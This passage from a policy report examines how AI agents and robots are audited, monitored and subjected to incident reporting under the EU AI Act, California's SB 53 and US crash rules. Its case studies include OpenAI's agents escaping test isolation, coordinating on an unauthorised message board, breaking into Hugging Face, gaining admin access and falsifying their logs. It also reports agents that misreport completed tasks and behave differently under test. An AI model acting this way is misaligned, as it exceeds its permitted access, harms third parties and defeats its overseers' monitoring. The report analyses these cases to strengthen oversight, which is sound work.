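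Goyal and colleagues did not study agents, and the models in their first task took only five numbers as input. They suggest extending the method to documents and logs, which would probably matter more for an agent than another layer of the model. They also trained their probes on the true answers, which a working auditor often doesn't have. Still, they found that an auditor can sometimes trade one resource for another, which gives the two sides something to negotiate.

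An agent's auditor may also have to negotiate with several companies, since the vendor cannot give access to the internals of a model that another company owns. Under the AI Act, authorities may demand source code from the provider of a high-risk system, but only if they need it to assess compliance and other methods have proved insufficient.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose the manufacturer wants to show that the warehouse robot fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 trials. Completing 3,000 trials without a failure would therefore support the claim with 95% confidence. At 10 minutes each, the trials would take 500 hours.

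| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed if none fails | Time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 | About 300 | 50 hours |
| Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 500 hours |
| Fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 5,000 hours |
| Fewer than 1 failure in 1 million | About 3 million | 500,000 hours, or 57 years |

A test plan that allows for one failure needs about 4,740 trials, or 790 hours, to support the 1-in-1,000 claim. Even that claim may be too weak. Fifty robots that each pick 500 items a day make 25,000 picks, so a failure rate just under 1 in 1,000 would mean almost 25 failures a day. That is tolerable if the robots drop boxes, but not if they hit workers. This is another reason to give the robot a simple, separate safety scanner, because engineers can partly calculate the scanner's reliability from its known components instead of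 relying on trials alone.

A significant update may restart the count, because the earlier trials tested different software. With monthly updates, the manufacturer would need 6,000 hours of trials a year, and one test robot working 16 hours every day provides only 5,840. The manufacturer could repeat fewer trials if it showed that an update affected only one function. Showing this is feasible for software with separate modules but much harder for a single learned model, because retraining it to handle soft bags might also change how the robot moves near people.

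The calculation is also valid only if the trials resemble real work. Suppose a worker is crouching behind a pallet in one of every 200 tasks, and the robot never detects such a worker. If no trial includes a crouching worker, the robot could pass all 3,000 trials and still fail in real work five times as often as the manufacturer claims.

An agent's small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes about 82% of 200-step tasks without an error (0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). To complete 95% of them without an error, it would need to get about 99.97% of steps right. Real agents sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, but one mistake can also cause others.

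It is therefore better to test whole tasks than single steps. An auditor who sees the agent complete 59 tasks without an error can say with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 95% of the time. Testing an agent this way is much quicker than testing a robot, as long as the agent can work on a copy of the employer's systems without contacting real people.

### A hospital robot audited against the AI Act

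Because trials take so long, developers do much of their testing in simulation, where a robot can repeat a task thousands of times overnight without hurting anyone. *Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act* (Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt, 2026) examines what this means for compliance. It presents an audit framework and validates it on a real use case, robots that clean ventilation systems in EU hospitals. The robots' control software uses reinforcement learning: it learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

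The framework turns duties under the AI Act, including risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale, into audit criteria and governance practices for each stage of the robot's life. For a robot in a ventilation duct, a risk management criterion might limit how hard it presses against the duct wall, and a human oversight criterion might require that an operator can recover it if it gets stuck 10 metres inside.

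Lucaj and colleagues designed the framework around three difficulties. The robot may behave differently in a real duct than in the simulated one. Its learned policy is opaque, so an auditor cannot read its rules as they could with conventional control software. Responsibility is divided among several parties, so an auditor may need evidence from all of them. The robot also comes under the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation and rules specific to its field of use.

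The study found that auditing helped with both compliance and the system itself when it started early in development. It also found that existing audit methods are insufficient for such robots. Auditors developed those methods mainly for software that learns from labelled examples, where a test set can closely resemble real use. For a robot trained by reinforcement learning, much of the evidence of compliance comes from simulation, and good results there do not guarantee safety in a hospital.

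This is valuable evidence because so few researchers have audited a real robot against the Act. However, it covers only one use case, in a duct with no passers-by, and a framework that works there may need quite different criteria in a warehouse aisle. It shows how to derive criteria from the law but doesn't show that a robot meeting them is safe. Its legal side has also become more complicated since machinery was moved out of the main part of the AI Act in July 2026.

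An earlier pilot also supports starting early. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) examined the vision module of GARMI, a robot developed to assist older people. The team had analysed the ethics of its design thoroughly, but had not kept enough records of its data and models for anyone to audit the whole system. The auditors also found that the project needed to show compliance with data protection law, because the module recorded patients' faces, gestures and posture. Developers can fix both problems easily in a prototype, but they cannot recreate missing training records after sale.

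### How far to trust a simulation

*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks and defences, reports that safety guarantees from virtual tests often do not hold outside the laboratory. Simulators represent human behaviour and cluttered rooms poorly, and physically testing the most serious dangers could injure someone. *SimVerity* (2026) measured the gap for agents that control devices in a real home. Actions that had all passed in simulation received four different verdicts in the home, and camera images repeatedly showed lights that had not yet responded to a command. The tests covered only lights and a few isolated stand-ins for other devices, but if simulation is unreliable for lights, it is unlikely to be reliable for a robot arm in a crowded aisle.

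Auditors can check a simulation by repeating some of its successful runs in the real world. If 300 such repeats all succeed, auditors can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 simulated successes would fail in reality. They could not claim fewer than 1 in 1,000, even if the manufacturer had simulated a million tasks, because the number of real trials limits what they can conclude from the simulated ones.

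Choosing the real trials carefully can make them more informative. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) argues that gathering enough data from a new, unverified system in real use is often prohibitively expensive. It proposes a method for designing an audit's tests adaptively and tries it in two simulated environments and on recorded data from Waymo's cars. For the warehouse robot, an auditor might spend most of the trials on dim aisles and partly hidden workers. The results would then give a less reliable estimate of the average failure rate, unless the auditor corrected for how rarely those situations occur.

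### Examining live operation

A system may also behave differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can pick up signs of a test, such as invented company names or an inbox with only ten emails, without anyone intending it to. If the recruitment agent treats fictional candidates more carefully than real ones, its test results will overstate how carefully it treats real candidates.

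The auditor can make tests harder for the agent to recognise by mixing test cases into ordinary work. For example, the employer could add pairs of fictional applicants who differ only in age to a real vacancy. It should tell the recruiters in advance that this may happen, and remove the fictional applicants before any real applicant loses an interview to one. The auditor can also compare logs from testing with logs from normal use. If the agent checks the licence register twice in tests but only once in live work, the tests are not representative of its normal behaviour.

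Before an agent goes live, it can work on real vacancies with its outgoing messages blocked. This shows whom it would have contacted, but not how it would have handled their replies. The AI Act also allows providers to test Annex III systems in real conditions before sale, normally for up to six months. Providers need an authority's approval and usually participants' informed consent. That consent is difficult to obtain when an agent searches the profiles of 2,000 strangers.

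Auditors should check what happened in the outside system rather than rely on the agent's account. Nannini and colleagues describe research by Shapira and others in which agents reported completing tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. In the same research, a compromised agent taught others to bypass safety policies, which an auditor who tests agents one at a time would not find.

Testing every combination of agents soon becomes impractical. If the recruitment product uses four agents and customers run three versions of each, there are 81 combinations. Testing each combination on 59 tasks would take 4,779 test runs, not counting agents that belong to candidates or other companies. Davis and colleagues found that, in audits of several connected systems, the upstream and downstream parts were often evaluated separately. The vendor could reduce the work by supporting only a few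 combinations and blocking the rest.

### When a change requires a new audit

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. For a static model, someone has to decide to release a new version, so the provider at least knows when to ask whether the change is substantial. An agent can change without a release. Nannini and colleagues separate three kinds of change:

- **Planned adaptation.** The agent chooses tools from a documented list or learns within one session. This is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it.
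- **Continued learning.** The provider retrains the model on data from use, or the model updates itself. This may be a substantial modification unless the original assessment covered it.
- **Emergent drift.** The agent finds uses for its tools that nobody planned, or builds up memory that gradually changes how it works. Here it may be unclear when the change happened, or whether there was one.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) adds that the Act requires people to judge whether two versions in use at the same time are the same system, as well as whether a system is still the same after an update. The recruitment agent's vendor assesses one product, but after six months of building up separate memories, the copies at a hospital and a logistics company may choose candidates quite differently. An audit of one would then be poor evidence about the other.

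Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable emergent drift cannot currently comply with legal requirements. They reason that if a provider cannot tell when an agent's behaviour leaves the range the provider has assessed, it cannot meet the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after sale.

This is wrong about current law. The high-risk rules did not apply when the paper appeared in April 2026 and still do not, so a vendor can sell such a recruitment agent without breaking them.

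The argument is much stronger as a prediction for December 2027. The Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and requires providers to evaluate continuing compliance. A vendor that could not tell its agent had begun to favour younger candidates could hardly claim to do either. But "untraceable" drift could mean drift that the vendor cannot detect, or drift that it detects but cannot explain. The Act's requirements on accuracy and logging depend on what is appropriate for the system and do not clearly include a causal explanation of every change. A vendor that measured its shortlists, noticed the shift and reset the agent's memory might comply without knowing which stored note caused the shift.

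The claim is therefore best read as a limit on design. Vendors can make drift easier to trace by restricting what an agent remembers, fixing its list of tools and saving its state regularly. These measures make the agent less adaptable, which some customers will dislike, but a vendor that rejects them will struggle to show compliance.

### What continuous monitoring can detect

Nannini and colleagues describe a minimum arrangement for monitoring. The provider saves versions of the agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals and continuously compares the agent's behaviour with the original assessment results. Automatic alarms start a reassessment when the difference passes a threshold, and the provider follows a written procedure to decide whether the change is a substantial modification. Yang and colleagues likewise recommend continuous risk assessment instead of one-time certification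 for physical systems that learn or receive updates.

Small deployments produce too little data to detect drift quickly. Suppose people over 40 made up 40% of the agent's shortlists at its assessment and now make up 30%. An employer needs about 180 shortlisted candidates for an 80% chance of detecting the change. With ten names per vacancy, that means 18 vacancies, or nine months for an employer that fills two a month. The vendor could collect the same number in less than a week from 50 such employers. But if only one employer's copy of the agent had drifted, the pooled figures would barely change.

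Staff may start to ignore alarms if too many are false. If the vendor checks 20 measures each week and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect about one false alarm a week. Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but let real drift continue for longer.

Monitoring is most useful for detecting gradual changes that do limited harm before someone notices them. It cannot replace testing a robot before sale, because the first sign of a fault may be an injury. But the two can support each other. For example, braking distances recorded over months of normal work would give the manufacturer far more trials than any test programme could run.

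### Assessors inside the AI companies

Neither a vendor nor an ordinary auditor can see much of how a developer trains and uses its most capable models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had been given access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

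Placing assessors inside a company gives them better access. They can learn how the company works before something goes wrong and examine models it has not released. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, by contrast, outside investigators had six days and could not query the main model involved.

Anthropic compares its embedded assessors to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but the assessors are less independent, because a bank cannot choose its examiners or negotiate the terms of their work. Embedded assessors need the company's consent for access, so an organisation whose research relies on that access has a reason to avoid serious conflict with the company, even if nobody threatens to withdraw it. Redactions may be justified, since a report could reveal a security weakness, but readers cannot judge whether a company has removed only what it had to. Notified bodies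 also receive fees from the companies they assess, but the law bars them from consultancy that would compromise their independence, and public authorities supervise them.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) offers a more exact way to judge such arrangements, grading the auditor's independence from the company, whether the auditor's tools share an underlying model with the system under audit, and the quality of the evidence. The second criterion matters because an assessor who uses a developer's model to read thousands of logs from the same model may inherit its blind spots. The paper notes that ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, deals only with impartiality. Companies could publish all three grades for their embedded assessors, which would be more informative than just calling them independent.

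Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators, who have deep access, with a larger group of outside auditors, who are more independent but see less. Buyers and regulators need both. Embedded evaluators might find that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, but they are unlikely to find that one employer's recruitment agent filters by graduation year, because they do not examine that employer's tools, settings or results.

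### Whether regulators can check the work

EU law gives authorities considerable powers to examine AI systems, but the authorities also need engineers, equipment and agreed test methods. The AI Act requires national authorities to have enough staff with expertise in AI, and provides for EU testing facilities to support them. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

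Practice lags behind these plans. HealthAI's *Translating the EU AI Act into Action* (2026), based partly on 20 consultations, found in May that notified bodies had too little capacity. The July postponement gives them more time but no additional engineers. Funding alone will not solve the problem for agents, because Nannini and colleagues find that researchers have not yet published adequate methods for evaluating drift in multi-agent systems. Even a fully staffed authority would have to develop some of its own tests.

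The UK has similar plans and gaps. In September 2026, it published a toolkit for managing the risks of AI in the public sector, along with a roadmap for making outside AI assurance a recognised profession. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* reports that an accompanying analysis identified the security of agents as under-studied. The toolkit calls for adversarial testing by external experts but does not specify how independent they must be.

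Authorities can check a random sample of a robot manufacturer's 3,000 trials instead of repeating them all. If the manufacturer has misreported 5% of the trials, an inspector who checks 59 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one misreported trial. This works only if the manufacturer has kept video and movement records of every trial, so authorities should make record-keeping a requirement before testing begins.

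## Reporting and investigating incidents

Audits miss some faults, so regulators also require companies to monitor a system after release and report what goes wrong. The provider of a CV-scoring model can do much of this by comparing its scores with later results. But an agent or a robot may cause harm inside another company's network or on a public road, where others may learn of it before the provider does.

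Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems. The recruitment agent's vendor might therefore have to study what happens when candidates' personal agents answer its messages. Employers will hold much of that data and must pass relevant information from their own monitoring to the vendor.

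### Who must report what, and how fast

If a high-risk system causes a serious incident, Article 73 requires its provider to report the incident to the authority of the country where it happened. The provider usually has 15 days from becoming aware of the incident, and the first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authority, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authority.

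Some products fall under their own laws. The surgical robot's manufacturer will report injuries under medical device law, which has similar deadlines, and will use Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission still has to write a matching reporting duty for the warehouse robot's safety AI. Until it does, the authorities will learn of a worker's injury mainly through the employer's accident report under national law, and that report may contain little about the robot's software.

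Since August 2025, the AI Act has separately required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for these reports. It also calls for updates every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

California's SB 53 covers developers of the largest models, including unreleased ones. An incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, and members of the public can also submit reports, according to the statute text on Counsel Stack. Every three months, large developers must also send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty for large developers at $1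 million per violation.

A standing order from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The order also covers some driver-assistance systems.

| Regime | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to the national authority | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | In practice, 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
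| EU model duties and code of practice | Developers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | The same harms; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 1 January 2026 |
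| US crash reporting order | Manufacturers and operators, to NHTSA | Crashes involving, for example, a death, hospital treatment, an airbag or a pedestrian; also lesser crashes of automated vehicles | 5 days; monthly for lesser crashes with damage above $1,000 | Current version: June 2025 |

New York and Illinois have followed California in enacting frontier AI laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law will set a 72-hour reporting deadline from 2027.

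### Events that nobody has to report

Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists "loss of control" among the incidents that California's SB 53 covers, but a California State Assembly analysis shows that it counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk. The online summary *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* gives the threshold for that risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

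The fourth category, which does not require an injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

The regimes generally do not cover near misses. If the warehouse robot stops five centimetres from a worker's head, nobody has to report it to an authority, because nobody was hurt. The US crash order also excludes dangerous events that do not involve a crash. When Waymo's cars blocked traffic during the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, the company did not have to report the blockage under the order, although it could have delayed an ambulance.

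Harm spread over many small actions is also easy to miss. Suppose 400 employers use the recruitment agent, each fills two vacancies a month, and the agent wrongly excludes three candidates per vacancy because of their age. The agent then excludes 2,400 people a month, but each employer sees only six exclusions, too few to reveal a pattern. Age discrimination on this scale could well be a serious incident under Article 73. But the vendor's reporting deadline runs from when it becomes aware of the incident, and a vendor that never compares results by age may never find out. Its monitoring plan therefore matters more here than the deadline.

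### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents being tested were meant to be isolated from the internet and from each other. They got around both restrictions, and hundreds of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, although no person had told them to attack the company.

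The main model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI (2026) said it had never planned to release, but one of its commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved. Both ran with reduced safeguards because the test was meant to measure their full abilities.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the following sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
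| 4–5 July | Agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | After repairs, agents regain internet access and rebuild the message board |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert at OpenAI starts an investigation, which connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |

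The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although colleagues had seen it in use weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. A duty to report incidents within five days of becoming aware of them would have helped little, because the people responsible for reporting did not yet know what was happening.

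### What METR could and could not establish

OpenAI invited METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, including some that wrote in their reasoning traces that the attack was outside the scope of their task.

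The investigation also changed the explanation for the break-in. In July, OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to get the test's solutions, but METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had reached an answer. The authorities would need to know this to judge a remedy, since better protection of the answers would not have removed that reason for breaking in. The changed explanation also shows why a first report within a few days is only a starting point.

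METR had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, but this evidence was incomplete. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated from this that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity on the main message board. Some agents had also communicated elsewhere. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

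Agents had also deliberately falsified entries in over 7% of the transcripts. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR saw no agent succeed in deleting or rewriting its records afterwards, but could not rule this out, partly because agents gained administrator access to some OpenAI systems before staff copied the message board. This is strong practical support for keeping logs where the agent cannot reach them.

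There was far too much material for people to read in six days, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They made errors that METR did not notice for some time, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it. The broad findings are fairly secure because METR could check them against the messages, but its accounts of particular agents' motives are less certain.

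The agreed scope excluded several of the most important questions. METR did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the agents got into other companies' systems, how training had produced the behaviour or whether the planned remedies would work. It also could not run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR stated that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that, in deciding how to draft the report, it took into account the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. That is a good reason not to treat an invited investigation as a replacement for an official one.

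### Which duties applied to a system under test

Article 73 did not apply, because the high-risk rules have not started and the models were not high-risk systems. Even after December 2027, the AI Act will generally exclude research and testing before a product goes on the market. The exception is testing in real-world conditions, during which providers must report serious incidents. OpenAI had designed its test to be isolated, so it would be hard to classify as a real-world test, even though it had real-world effects.

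The duties on model developers fit more closely but raise the same problem. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. That exclusion seems to cover the main model, but it does not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in METR's largest set. OpenAI also reports that Sol agents copied some private test data from Hugging Face. OpenAI has signed the code of practice, so there is a reasonable argument that it had five days from 20 July to report Sol's part in a serious cybersecurity breach. It disclosed the incident in a blog post within that time, but the post does not count as a report to the AI Office.

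California's SB 53, by contrast, covers internal models, but this break-in caused no known death or injury and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. OpenAI might have had to report the agents' falsified records as deception of their developer, but only if the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the incident and that its author, state senator Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake. According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California in August to strengthen it.

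Hugging Face, the victim, may have had the clearest duty to report the incident. Under EU and UK data protection law, a company that suffers a breach of personal data must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Hugging Face would have had to do so if the private data the agents obtained included personal data covered by those laws. The company whose agents caused the breach has no equivalent duty to report an attack on someone else.

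### Enquiries, demands and a lawsuit

No authority had received a full account through a reporting duty, so several had to ask for one. The UK's data protection regulator made enquiries. Uuk reports that the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. O'Flaherty (2026) reports for the International Bar Association that, by then, Anthropic's and Meta's agents had also hacked companies after they were mistakenly given internet access during tests.

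The AI Office's powers to examine models took effect on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the Commission can now fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The unit using these powers has only 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A group of 15 states also asked OpenAI for more transparency. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as "released", which conflicts with OpenAI's account, and several duties depend on whether a model has been released.

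California went furthest, with its attorney general subpoenaing OpenAI and then suing it on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and its caption does not mention SB 53. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

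No court has yet ruled on the state's claims, and it is easy to confuse them with what investigators have found.

| Statement | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| About 700 agents took part in the attack | METR | Independent finding, based on records from OpenAI |
| Staff saw warning signs in late May | OpenAI | The company's own account |
| The attack was foreseeable, and OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | California Attorney General | Allegation |
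| OpenAI lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing | California Attorney General, citing an admission by OpenAI | Allegation until the court sees the evidence |
| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | California Attorney General | Allegation; OpenAI says it has engaged constructively |

Accounts differ on how OpenAI discovered the incident. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself has said that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In its published account, OpenAI says that its own alert led it to the agents and that it then notified Hugging Face. METR's investigation cannot settle this because OpenAI's response was outside its scope.

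### The Cruise collision and the missing 20 feet

The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023 was on a public road under a state permit. Cruise clearly had to report the crash, but there was a dispute about whether it had reported everything that happened.

Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they met regulators. California's motor vehicle department said that Cruise showed it a video ending when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had intended to play the video and let regulators see the dragging for themselves. Nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging, and internet problems interrupted the video in some meetings. The firm blamed poor judgment and an "us versus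 them" attitude to regulators, but did not conclude that Cruise had set out to mislead them.

The motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million because its written crash reports had left out the dragging. In November 2024, it admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a further $500,000. That admission went beyond what the firm Cruise hired had concluded ten months earlier.

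As a result, Cruise recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles to change how they respond after a crash. Its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise's agreement with NHTSA required a plan for better crash reporting and regular information about the vehicles' operation.

The reporting rules changed less. In June 2025, NHTSA extended its deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to the current five. The longer deadline may make first reports more complete, but it would not have helped in the Cruise case, because the company had the crucial fact within a day. California's motor vehicle department proposed in 2025 that companies also report hard braking and immobilised vehicles, which would alert it to some near misses.

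### What the investigators needed

In the Cruise case, regulators needed the original recording because a written summary can leave out twenty feet of movement that a complete video would show, even if every sentence in the summary is true. A crash report could therefore include the sensor recording from shortly before impact until the vehicle's final stop, with penalties for leaving anything out. This is feasible for a vehicle because the event is short and the company knows where the recording is.

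Investigators would have needed more than a single recording to explain the Hugging Face break-in. METR had said in July that an independent investigator should be able to run the models involved in such an incident, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports. METR received most of the transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but it had neither the main model nor the training data. None of the reporting duties in the table would automatically have given it access to either.

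An investigator also needs to know about earlier warnings. METR had already documented 44 cases in which AI agents from several companies acted against their users' intentions. If OpenAI had kept a register of such events that its security staff could search, someone might have connected the May sightings with the July outage. Hospitals and airlines use near-miss registers for this purpose. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not punish anyone. Reporting also gives them some protection from penalties.

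If companies had to report every near miss, a large robot fleet might generate thousands of reports a month, more than a unit of 36 people could read. Companies might also stop looking for problems they would have to disclose. A workable rule would require companies to log near misses, send the authority monthly totals by type, and submit full reports only on the most serious. The US crash order already uses a similar two-speed system for collisions. For AI models, the most serious cases should include any in which an agent gains unauthorised access to an outside system, even if no one is hurt and the developer has not released the model.

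Someone must also have the power to investigate without an invitation. The US National Transportation Safety Board can investigate serious transport accidents, subpoena evidence and publish its view of the probable cause. Courts cannot use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which keeps the investigation of causes separate from disputes over liability. No equivalent body exists for AI agents. California's lawyers can compel evidence, but they are trying to win a case. METR was free to look for causes but saw only what OpenAI agreed to show it.
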